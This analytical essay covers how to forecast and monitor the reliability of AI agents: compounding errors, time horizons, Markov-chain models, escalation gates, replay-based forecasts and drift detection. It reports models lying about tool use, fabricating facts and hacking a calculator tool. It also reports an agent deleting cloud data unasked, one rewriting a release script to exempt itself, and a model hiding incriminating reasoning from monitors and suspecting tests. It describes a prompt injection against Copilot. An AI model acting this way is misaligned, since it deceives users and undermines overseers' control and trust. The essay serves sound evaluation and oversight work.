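Success rates depart most clearly from p^T in a task where the agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with 8 links and 13% with 16. If errors were independent, it would have succeeded 0.87² = 76% of the time with 16 links. The success rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs each, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large. A company that tested only short cases and extrapolated would have greatly overestimated the agent's reliability on long ones.

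Shortening the models' visible history made Mittal's agents decline faster, but Sinha and colleagues found that removing old turns reduced self-conditioning. Old turns can contain both mistakes the agent might imitate and information it needs, so deleting them could help or harm, depending on the workflow.

Results on more realistic tasks are less uniform. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs. With a standard set-up, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on those that take two hours or more. A score with partial credit for unfinished work fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. Many document tasks that take a person an hour need fewer than ten tool calls.

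Khanal and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that reliability falls faster than independent errors would predict. They treat tasks in the 30-to-120-minute group as four times as long as the shortest ones, and on that assumption eight of the ten models did better than independence predicts. DeepSeek V3, for example, should have dropped from 92.9% to about 74%, but scored 84.8%. They rely on weaker models such as Qwen3 30B, which scored 22.2% instead of the predicted 33%.

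#### A working week at 50%

Newer agents can handle far longer tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon has reached about a working week and doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The figures come from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

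A success rate of 50% is far too low for paying invoices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula for other rates:

horizon at success rate p = (50% horizon) × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

where β describes how steeply a model's success falls with task length. If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a horizon of 10 hours at 80% and only 24 minutes at 99%. The last figure is an extrapolation into a range where a benchmark with few tasks provides little evidence.

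Benchmark horizons may also transfer poorly to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark with those OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based lengths were 33 and 41 times as long. Different ways of measuring could explain some of the gap, but a company would be unwise to assume that a published horizon applies to its purchasing department.

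### Fitting a Markov chain to past runs

Multiplying the success probabilities of single decisions treats every mistake as final, but real agents sometimes recover. An absorbing Markov chain can represent such recoveries. It consists of states, including end states that a run never leaves, and the probabilities of moving between them. Software engineers have used such chains to model reliability since at least 1980. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adapts them to language-model agents in a method called TraceToChain.

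The method takes recordings of an agent's runs and groups similar steps into a handful of states, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying. It then counts how often each state leads directly to each of the others and to each of two end states, success and failure.

Suppose a chain for the invoice agent has only two working states:

| From | To ordinary work | To an exception | To completed | To failed |
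|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 70% | 10% | 18% | 2% |
| Exception | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |

Let w be the probability that a case now in ordinary work is eventually completed, and x the same probability for a case in an exception. Each equals the average over the possible next states:

w = 0.70w + 0.10x + 0.18

x = 0.50w + 0.30x

The solution is w = 78.75% and x = 56.25%. For larger chains, the same calculation in matrix form is (I − Q)⁻¹R, where Q contains the probabilities of moving between working states and R contains the probabilities of moving directly from a working state to success. The chain can also give the probability of completion within a fixed number of steps.

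A chain shows how a change in the agent's mix of states affects whole cases. If the agent ran into exceptions 20% of the time instead of 10%, and so stayed in ordinary work 60% of the time, completion would fall from 79% to 70%, even if it handled each exception as well as before. However, the calculation depends on accurate transition probabilities, and those fitted to clerks' cases describe the clerks' behaviour rather than the agent's.

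#### Probabilities for steps nobody has seen

Some transitions never occur in the recordings. TraceToChain uses add-one smoothing, which pretends that each possible transition happened once more than it did:

probability of moving from i to j = (count of i to j + 1) / (count of i + m + 2),

where m is the number of working states and the 2 stands for success and failure. This stops the chain from treating a rare transition as impossible. The probability it assigns to an unseen transition, though, depends only on how often the analyst observed state i and how many states the analyst defined. With six states and 50 observations, every unseen transition gets 1/58, or 1.7%, whether it is a plausible accident or something the software forbids.

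With many states, add-one smoothing can assign most of the probability to outcomes that were never observed. The most detailed description of the purchasing log has 668 states. If one of them occurred 50 times and led to five different outcomes, the 665 outcomes that never followed it would get a combined probability of 92%. TraceToChain avoids this by using few states, usually between 5 and 12. But a state with no observations would still get equal probabilities of success and failure, and a situation that fits none of the states, such as the agent's first split invoice, wouldn't appear in the chain.

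#### Tests of fit

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* accepts a chain only if it passes two tests. The first checks whether the step before the current one helps to predict the next, using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for complexity. If the earlier step helps, the current state leaves out something important. The second, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the number of steps in successful runs with the number the chain predicts.

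The tests detect different faults. In 15 simulated sets of runs in which the previous step mattered, the first test rejected all of the chains and the second rejected none. The second test also can't detect a wrong completion rate, because it uses only successful runs. If a run has a 10% chance of ending at each step, the successful runs have the same distribution of lengths whether 90% or 60% of endings are successes.

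For a fuller check, the paper fitted chains to 200 runs of each of seven simulated agent frameworks and compared them with 200 other runs. The predicted probability of completion within a given number of steps was never more than 5.3 percentage points off. But the runs came from Markov chains with added noise, so the check shows that the method can recover a chain where one exists. The paper acknowledges that real agents may not behave like Markov chains.

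Real recordings would remove that weakness but not the problem of distribution shift. Both halves of the data come from the same agent doing the same work in the same period. If a new supplier or model version is introduced next month, neither half will contain an example of it, so the change won't affect how well the chain fits the second half.

### Handing the difficult steps to a person

A company doesn't have to let the agent complete every case alone. Pal and Bhattacharya propose an escalation gate that hands a decision to a person if any of these holds:

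- The log contains fewer than a minimum number of examples of the state. They use 50.
- The next step is too uncertain. They measure this by the entropy of the recorded next steps, −Σ p × log₂ p, where p is the share of each step. An entropy of 2 bits is as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely steps.
- The average amount of money in the state is too large. The score is logarithmic and runs from 0 to 1, and they escalate above 0.6. If the highest average were €1 million, this would correspond to about €4,000.

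The small matching invoices, which clerks pay 95% of the time, have an entropy of only 0.33 bits and 400 examples, so the agent would handle them on its own.

The gate counts how many examples the log has of the current state, but not how many of them include the agent's chosen step. This is harmless for Pal and Bhattacharya's simulated agent, which always takes the most common step. But if a language-model agent decided to block a small matching invoice, its decision would pass the gate because of those 400 examples, even though only 12 of them are blocks. A gate for such an agent should also count the examples of the chosen step in that state.

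On the full purchasing log, with the entropy limit at 2 bits, the gate leaves 72.2% of steps to the agent, but only 49.6% of cases finish without an escalation. With the limit at 1.5 bits, the agent keeps 53.3% of steps, and 7.1% of cases finish without an escalation.

If escalations were spread randomly across decisions, a case with five decisions would avoid them only 20% of the time at the looser limit. The actual figure is 49.6% because difficult steps cluster in difficult cases. The collapse at the stricter limit comes from 33 states that had an entropy between 1.5 and 2 bits in the chronological test and passed the other two checks. They made up only 13.4% of the decisions in the later cases, but 69.1% of those cases passed through at least one. Most involve routine events such as creating an order item or recording an invoice. A small change to the limit can therefore determine whether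 most cases need a person.

### A forecast that was too low

Pal and Bhattacharya also predicted what share of the later cases would go right with this arrangement. For each case, they multiplied the estimated accuracies of the agent's steps, counting an escalated step as 100% accurate. They then averaged these products over the cases and called the result safe completion.

| Entropy limit | Predicted safe completion | Achieved | Cases with no escalation and every step matching | Escalations per case |
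|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 52.0% | 55.6% | 3.3% | 3.02 |
| 2 bits | 40.4% | 49.6% | 16.1% | 2.26 |
| 2.25 bits | 35.4% | 45.2% | 23.1% | 1.90 |

(The 49.6% here is the share of later cases that went right, and equals the earlier 49.6% only by coincidence.)

At 2 bits, the forecast for completed cases was 9.2 points too low, although the step-level forecast for the same agent had been 3.8 points too high. Pal and Bhattacharya explain that multiplying the step-level rates treats matches as independent, but a case that follows the usual route at one point tends to keep following it. Suppose each case has two decisions, and the agent matches 70% of the records at each. Independence predicts that both match in 49% of cases. But if 70% of cases are routine throughout, the rest are unusual throughout, and the agent matches only the routine ones, both decisions match in 70% of cases.

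A company shouldn't count on this as a safety margin, because the test returns the agent to the recorded path after each mismatch. A live agent's completion rate could be lower than the forecast if its early mistakes create states it handles badly, or higher if many of its departures from the record are good decisions.

#### Are the people always right?

Safe completion counts every escalated step as correct, even if the reviewer makes a mistake. An agent that escalated everything would therefore score 100%, and tightening the gate can never lower the score.

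At 2 bits, 42.3% of the later cases had no escalation, and the agent matched every step in 16.1% of all cases, or 38% of those it handled alone. Among cases with at least one escalation, 58% counted as safe. The escalated cases probably include the more difficult ones, yet they did better, at least partly because the agent does not have to match the steps it handed over for a case to count as safe.

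If reviewers were right 95% of the time, the achieved 49.6% would drop to roughly 44%. This assumes that their mistakes are independent and that the successful cases with escalations had about four each, the average for cases with escalations. A reviewer who sees 200 routine requests a day may be right less often, which is one reason to test the agent and reviewers together on fresh cases.

A company can still use the table to choose a limit. Raising the limit from 1.5 to 2.25 bits saves 112 human decisions per 100 cases but loses about 10 safe completions, so the lower limit requires about 11 more human decisions for each additional safe completion. If each decision takes two minutes, a person spends about 22 minutes to prevent one case from departing from the record, and some of those departures would have done no harm.

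## Forecasting behaviour by replaying past work

A match rate penalises an agent for good steps that the log doesn't contain, and reweighting old outcomes fails for steps that people never took. A company can avoid both problems by taking only the situations from the log, letting the new agent act in each one, and judging the results directly. OpenAI does this with old ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. It published the method, called Deployment Simulation, in June 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues).

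The study forecasts faults such as pretending to have searched the web, which are not the mistakes a purchasing department worries about. But OpenAI later compared the forecasts with what the models did in use, which makes this an unusually direct test of whether old records can be used to predict a new model's behaviour.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method works as follows:

1. Sample recent conversations with the current model at random.
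2. Cut each one off after a user's message, just before the model's reply.
3. Have the new model write that reply.
4. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of categories to track.
5. Fix the grading instructions for each category and have another model grade every reply. The share it flags is the forecast.
6. After release, grade the new model's real replies with the same instructions and compare.

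If a replay of 200,000 conversations produces 50 flagged replies in a category, for example, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.

In a replay, the state is the old model's conversation up to the point where it is cut, and the action is the new model's reply, so the log doesn't have to contain that action. An invoice agent that overrides automatic checks would do so in a replay too, and a grader could judge the override even though no clerk ever made one. But the mix of situations still comes from the log, so a replay leaves out any that the agent's own choices would create.

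Williams and colleagues replay only one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. That result is plausible for chats, where a person steers the conversation after every reply, but it's weak evidence about an agent that takes 20 steps on its own.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were versions that reason before answering. For GPT-5.4, the team tracked 20 categories, 11 for harmful content such as harassment and nine for misaligned behaviour such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, software that calls the models directly, and every conversation with an attached file, although a good deal of office work happens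 in those settings.

An older model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies both before and after release. Using the same grader makes the comparison fair but hides the grader's mistakes. If it missed half of all fabricated facts both times, the forecast could look perfect while the true rate was twice the measured one.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Williams and colleagues tested whether Deployment Simulation could predict if a fault would become more or less common with the new model. They compared its predictions with those from Challenging Prompts, a standard OpenAI test that uses past conversations in which a model misbehaved. The comparison covered nine content categories over three releases, or 27 changes, and in 13 of these the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%).

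Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts concern extremism. Every model had passed the whole extremism test, so Challenging Prompts predicted no change there. Without extremism, it predicts 7 out of 10 changes correctly, while the method it is compared with predicts 9. Over all 27 changes, the totals are 16 and 20.

The method does best on rates that change a lot, but before release a company knows only how large the forecast change is, not how large the actual change will be. According to the published rates, the simulation forecast 12 changes by a factor of at least 1.5, and 10 of them went in the predicted direction, which is still a good record for such an inexpensive test.

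The forecasts also tracked the size of the rates. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates was 0.91. In the median case, the larger of the two rates was 1.5 times the smaller, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

The simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates about as well as simply assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. Across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for that assumption, with a median error of a factor of about 1.5 for both. A high correlation is unsurprising here because the actual rates range from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000, and common faults tend to stay common from one model to the next.

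In a formal test, Williams and colleagues found no support for their main hypothesis, that the simulation would beat last period's rates (p = 0.66). They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of faults. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Some of the categories show why:

| Faults per 100,000 replies | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
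|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |

This way of scoring gives common faults a lot of weight, and the simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded, so replay may still be useful. The simulation's forecast was more accurate than last period's rate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was more accurate in only 3 of the 9 categories where rates changed less, because last period's rate is hard to beat when little has changed.

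GPT-5.4 lied about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and no amount of data on GPT-5.2's own replies could have revealed that increase. This is the best argument for running the replay. A company could reasonably use last period's rate as its default forecast and use replay to look for large changes.

Replay can also reveal faults nobody was looking for. In calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, the model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting it as a web search. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have caught this before release, though the evidence covers only one fairly common behaviour, identified in hindsight.

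An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. A behaviour that occurred in about 3 of every 100,000 conversations would have produced 20 cases on average, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. This calculation assumes that the audit detects anything that appears ten times, and rarer failures need other methods.

#### Changes to the preregistration

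Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts and statistical tests in advance, but later changed the forecasts and some of the inputs. They filed the first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, and they kept the same categories, measurement period and tests.

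The analysis contained two errors, which were found after the outcomes were known. A calculation mistake made Challenging Prompts look weaker than it was. GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts was also miscopied as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made last period's rates look less predictive than they were.

| Version | Better than last period's rates | p | Better than Challenging Prompts | p |
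|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 categories | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20, before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, after seeing outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues rightly say that the final result against Challenging Prompts shouldn't count as confirmatory. The comparison was also an easy one, because they converted scores on hard prompts into real-world rates by fitting a separate line for each category to data from only three earlier models.

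OpenAI's summary calls the GPT-5.4 predictions preregistered without mentioning the revision. The team couldn't have tuned the April forecasts to the outcomes, but it filed them after the model's release, so they couldn't have informed the decision to release it. The forecasts filed before release had no statistically significant advantage over either alternative.

### Changed conversations or an unfaithful replay

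A forecast can miss because the new model's users bring different conversations, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues separate the two by running one more replay after release, with the new model on its own conversations. Then

forecast / actual rate = (forecast / second replay) × (second replay / actual rate).

The first factor compares the same model in the same artificial environment on old and new conversations, so it measures the change in input. The second compares the replay with reality on the new conversations, so it measures the error due to the artificial environment.

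Suppose a replay of old invoices predicts that an agent will pay the wrong amount on 20 invoices in 1,000, but it does so on 24. Replaying the new invoices gives 30. The first factor, which compares the two replays, is 20/30, or 0.67. The second, which compares the replay of the new invoices with what the agent did, is 30/24, or 1.25. The forecast was only 17% too low because two larger errors partly cancelled out, and the next forecast may be much further off.

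For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. The worst was for calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 per 100,000 but occurred at 35.2, a factor of 21. Chance can't explain this gap, because the forecast corresponds to about three flagged replies in a replay of about 200,000 conversations, and the actual rate would have produced about 70. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause of such errors was a difference between the software they used to run the model and the software behind ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. With a perfectly faithful environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

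A company can estimate the environment error before release by also replaying the old model and comparing the result with its actual rate. GPT-5.2's replayed harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000, about two thirds of the actual 56.0. Scaling up GPT-5.4's forecast of 36.5 in the same proportion gives 54.4, much closer to the actual 63.4. However, the correction isn't reliable, since it improves the forecast in five of the nine content categories with published figures and worsens it in four. It also can't help with a fault that the old model never showed.

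#### Why a small input shift is not reassuring

The comparison does not show that changes in the input hardly matter, because the GPT-5.2 conversations date from December and January, the GPT-5.4 ones date from March, and both come from the same product with much the same users. It does include one effect of the new model's own behaviour, since GPT-5.4's conversations contain its earlier replies.

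A company that replaces clerks with an agent makes a much bigger change. The agent may have permission to override checks, suppliers may learn what to write to get paid faster, and managers may start sending it work that clerks never did. Old cases contain few such requests, so a replay would seldom test how the agent handles them. Williams and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what models can do or which tools they have.

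The rates also drifted while the model stayed the same. In the typical category, they varied more over the weeks of one model's deployment than between successive models, although the largest changes were between models. Updates to the models' instructions may explain part of the drift. Williams and colleagues had sampled from a long period to get broad coverage, and now think that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts. If a company's work is seasonal, last month's cases may be a poor guide to the end of the financial year, so it may do better to replay cases from both periods and compare the results.

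### Forecasts from old public chats

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's private conversations. To find out how well these researchers could forecast behaviour without them, Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats.

Researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So for ordinary chat, conversations two or three years old still help predict how a new model will behave.

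Sheahan and Carroll (2026) examined the same approach with two more models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* About 95% of their forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. A company could use forecasts this accurate to distinguish a common fault from a very rare one, but not to distinguish an error rate of 1 reply in 1,000 from 1 in 200.

The forecasts were worst for six categories that they consider most relevant to agents, including calculator hacking, lying about tools and claiming to have completed work. They report raw errors about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of a factor of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories. Errors are at least 1 by definition, so if six of the eight were 37 times as large as the rest, the average would be far higher. The two figures presumably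 come from different calculations, and the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

The direction of the difference makes sense because a model has little opportunity to lie about a tool in a conversation that gives it no reason to use one. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where agent work is much less common than in Codex, so the comparison doesn't measure how inaccurate WildChat-based forecasts would be for a full-time agent.

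Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 of the conversations with 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97). This agreement doesn't show that either method predicts behaviour in deployment, because only the other companies know how often their models misbehave in use. The judge was also an OpenAI model, which may have favoured models trained to OpenAI's rules.

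### When the agent uses tools

Replaying a chat requires little more than the text, but an agent's next step also depends on files, databases and websites, which may have changed since someone did the original work. If an invoice agent checks whether the goods have arrived, today's database may show a receipt that didn't exist when the clerk decided. And a company can't run an untested agent on the live system, where it might pay the invoice a second time.

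Williams and colleagues' solution is a tool simulator, a second language model that writes the response each tool would have given. They tested it on about 120,000 trajectories (records of an agent's steps) from OpenAI employees' work with Codex. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 took over from a chosen point. The simulator could draw on:

- the original trajectory, so that an identical command gets an identical response, including any temporary failure
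- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services.

A judge model then saw the real continuation and the simulated one, in random order, and had to pick the real one. Without these aids, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

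That is a big improvement, but a realistic simulation can still be wrong. A simulated message that the goods have arrived looks just as realistic when they haven't, and a grader couldn't see any mistake in an agent's decision to pay because of it. The original trajectory also helps least when the new agent departs from it, which is when a company most needs the replay. The sample contains only work for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code, so tasks that relied on outside systems may be underrepresented.

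Comparing rates of misaligned behaviour is a better check. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding work, and the rates were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones.

For an invoice agent, a copy of the purchasing database restored to the date of each case would replace much of the simulator and be more accurate. The company would still have to simulate people's responses, such as a supplier's answer to a question that no clerk ever asked.

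### Later forecasts for coding agents

OpenAI first published forecasts of this kind as a pilot in the system card for GPT-5.4 (the safety report released with the model), and has used the method for later models. Some of the results most relevant to agents concern coding work by OpenAI's employees.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a replay that predicted GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's use inside the company. This is encouraging because it concerns an agent with tools rather than a chatbot. But some of the replayed work came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the log already contained situations that the new model had helped to create. A company about to deploy its first agent has no such data, though a short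 supervised trial could provide some.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks with two models. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference too large to attribute to chance. In one flagged case, Astra encountered a rule allowing releases only from the main version of the code. It rewrote the release script to make an exception and then tried to use it. This closely resembles the invoice agent's override, and a replay can find such behaviour even if no one in the log did the same.

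The count could be lower partly because the monitor missed some misbehaviour. The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning to raise flags, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than earlier models to write down anything incriminating.

Astra may also have behaved better because it suspected a test. Replay seemed to have solved this problem for chats. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for conventional tests. In the coding replay, though, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which a mix of models had done. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when tasks where either model showed such awareness were excluded. This weakens the explanation but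 doesn't rule it out, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

The simulated tools may be one of the clues. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that a judge mistook the simulated trajectory for the real one 47.5% of the time. The rate was lower for GPT-5.6 Sol (42%) and Astra (42.6%), but the judge had also changed from GPT-5.4 to the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, so the simulator hasn't necessarily become worse. It has to keep improving to fool newer models.

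No other developer appears to have published replay forecasts and checked them against its own deployments. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Astra with tools simulated by language models, but the institute designed the scenarios itself instead of taking them from past work. Astra sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in those simulations.

OpenAI has not been able to check all its forecasts. It published some for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but by July it had changed its replay software too much to compare those forecasts fairly with the real rates. A company can avoid this by saving the grading instructions, the grader and the tool simulator with each forecast, and using the saved grader on the agent's real work before switching to a better one.

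## Detecting change after deployment

Once the agent is at work, the company can count the agent's blind decisions instead of guessing how common they are. This doesn't require judging whether any decision was right. In the invoice workflow, the estimate of 93.8% assumed that 6% of decisions were blind, but the true share was 20%. Suppose the analyst takes 50 decisions, each from a different case, and raises an alarm if at least seven are blind. If the share is still 6%, the chance of a false alarm is about 3%. If the share is 20%, the chance of an alarm is about 90%.

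If the agent is still right on 96% of covered decisions and 60% of blind ones, the company can now correct its estimate to 88.8%. But those two accuracies may have changed as well, and the company can't detect that by counting.

### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example | Situations the agent meets | Its step in a given situation | The right step in a given situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
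| The mix of cases | More foreign invoices arrive | Different | Same | Same |
| The rules | Some invoices now need a tax certificate | Same | Same | Different |
| The model or a tool | The supplier updates the model | Same at first | Different | Same |
| How people treat the agent | Suppliers learn which invoices it pays without review | Different, but perhaps made to look ordinary | Same | Sometimes different |

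A new rule is the hardest change to notice because the invoices look the same and the agent treats them as before, so the problem is visible only in the outcomes.

A changed model is the easiest cause of drift to isolate. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) lists model updates, edited prompts and changing data as reasons an agent's output drifts. A company can separate the first two from the third by giving the agent the same 200 old cases every night. If two runs normally differ on about 8 cases and tonight's run differs from last night's on 31, the cause must be the model, its instructions or a tool, since the cases are identical.

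*Machine learning-based detection of concept drift in business processes* (Kraus and van der Aa, 2025) sorts changes by their timing into sudden ones, gradual ones in which old and new ways of working overlap, incremental ones made up of several small steps, and recurring ones such as seasonal changes.

### Inputs that somebody chooses

Reliability estimates from a log assume that future cases will be drawn at random from the same kind of work, but an attacker chooses cases deliberately. Suppose the invoice agent has a flaw that makes it pay any invoice containing a certain odd phrase, which ordinary suppliers use once in 100,000 invoices. A random test of 10,000 invoices has a 90% chance of missing the phrase, and the flaw lowers the agent's average reliability on ordinary suppliers' invoices by at most 0.001 percentage points. But a fraudster who discovers the phrase can put it in every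 invoice, and the agent will pay them all.

More random testing is a poor defence, because testers would need about 300,000 invoices to have a 95% chance of finding the phrase once. The Good-Turing estimate of unseen mass doesn't help either, because it predicts how often something new will appear by chance.

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads its user's emails and files. An outsider could send the user an email containing instructions for the assistant. If the user later asked about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak internal data. The text appeared to address the human recipient, which helped it get past a filter meant to catch such instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. Any monitor that looks for unusual inputs has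 the same weakness, because an attacker can reword the input until it looks normal.

People can also exploit an agent without hacking it. If suppliers learn that it pays invoices below €4,000 without review, some may split a €10,000 invoice into three. The logs cover small invoices like these well, so counting the state-action pairs with few logged examples would show better coverage than before.

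### Watching the order of steps

Process mining has its own detectors for changes in how work proceeds. Maaradji, Dumas and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Sudden and Gradual Drifts in Business Processes from Execution Traces*, describe a well-known one called ProDrift:

1. Put the completed cases in order of time. Treat two cases as the same if they differ only in the order of activities that can happen in parallel.
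2. Take the most recent cases, for example 100, as the detection window, and the 100 before them as the reference window.
3. Count how often each kind of case occurs in each window, and use a chi-square test to calculate how likely so large a difference would be if nothing had changed.
4. Move both windows forward by one case and repeat.
5. Report a change only if this probability stays below 5% for about a third of a window's length in successive tests. The change lies at the boundary between the windows.

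ProDrift can also adjust the windows, making them longer when the variety of cases grows and shorter when it shrinks.

On 72 artificial logs, ProDrift had an F-score above 0.9 and detected changes within about 40 cases on average. The F-score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real changes found, and a perfect score is 1. In 13 months of motor claims from an Australian insurer, ProDrift found three changes, which a business analyst at the company matched to one major and two minor software releases.

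Later comparisons were less favourable. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Process Concept Drift Detection*, Adams, Pitsch and colleagues (2023) gave ProDrift an F-score of only 0.60, even with its best settings. Most of its alarms were correct, and it located the changes it detected to within about 18 cases, but it missed many others. The highest F-score for any method was 0.86, and no method did well on every criterion.

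Noise is a bigger problem. When Kraus and van der Aa inserted random events into 30% of the cases, the share of changes that ProDrift found fell from 60% to almost zero. Their own detector turns a whole log into an image of how similar different periods are, and uses a computer-vision model to find changes in it. Its F-score was 0.83 without noise and 0.81 with noise in 60% of cases. Training the model on logs from the same generator helped its score, but it also scored 0.92 on a separate collection. The detector needs a complete log, so it is better suited to deciding which past cases still represent current work than to giving an early warning.

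These detectors have two further limits when used to monitor an agent. They work on completed cases, so they are slow to detect a problem that delays cases. They also check only the order of activities, so they miss an agent that pays the wrong supplier while following the usual steps in the usual order.

### Comparing two samples

The chi-square test in ProDrift is a two-sample test, which measures how surprising the difference between two samples would be if both came from the same source. Analysts can apply such tests to any recorded data, such as invoice amounts, suppliers or the agent's choice of tools.

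For emails and other text, an analyst can train a classifier to tell old items from new ones. If nothing has changed, the classifier should do no better than chance. On 500 emails not used in training, half old and half new, chance would give about 250 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 11. If the classifier gets 290 right, the emails have almost certainly changed, and the analyst can look at which words distinguished the new ones.

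With enough data, though, even trivial differences become statistically significant. If foreign invoices make up 5.0% of one sample of 100,000 invoices and 5.2% of another sample of the same size, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. The company should decide beforehand how large a change must be to matter.

### An alarm for new steps

In the invoice workflow, 1.2% of the clerks' future decisions, or 12 in every 1,000, should fall in pairs that the log doesn't contain. If 45 of the agent's first 1,000 decisions do, coverage has changed. If decisions are independent, the clerks' count would typically vary by about 3.5 either way, and it would reach 24 or more in fewer than one in 500 samples of 1,000 decisions.

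Allowing for runs of new steps within one case raised the forecast to 21 per 1,000. The agent's rate of 45 per 1,000 is still more than twice that, but the analyst should check that its new steps don't all come from two or three unusual cases.

The comparison also requires the original log to stay fixed. If the analyst adds each new pair to the log as it appears, a new kind of invoice that arrives 33 times is counted as new only once. Imenkamp and colleagues have a different purpose. They recalculate coverage as events arrive and adjust the length of the window so that a model of the process is built from enough recent data. In this comparison, a moving window would soon make the agent's new behaviour look normal.

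The next step is to classify the new pairs. If most involve unfamiliar actions in familiar states, such as overriding a check on an ordinary invoice, the agent is behaving differently from the clerks. If most involve unfamiliar states, either the incoming work has changed or the agent's earlier steps have created new situations.

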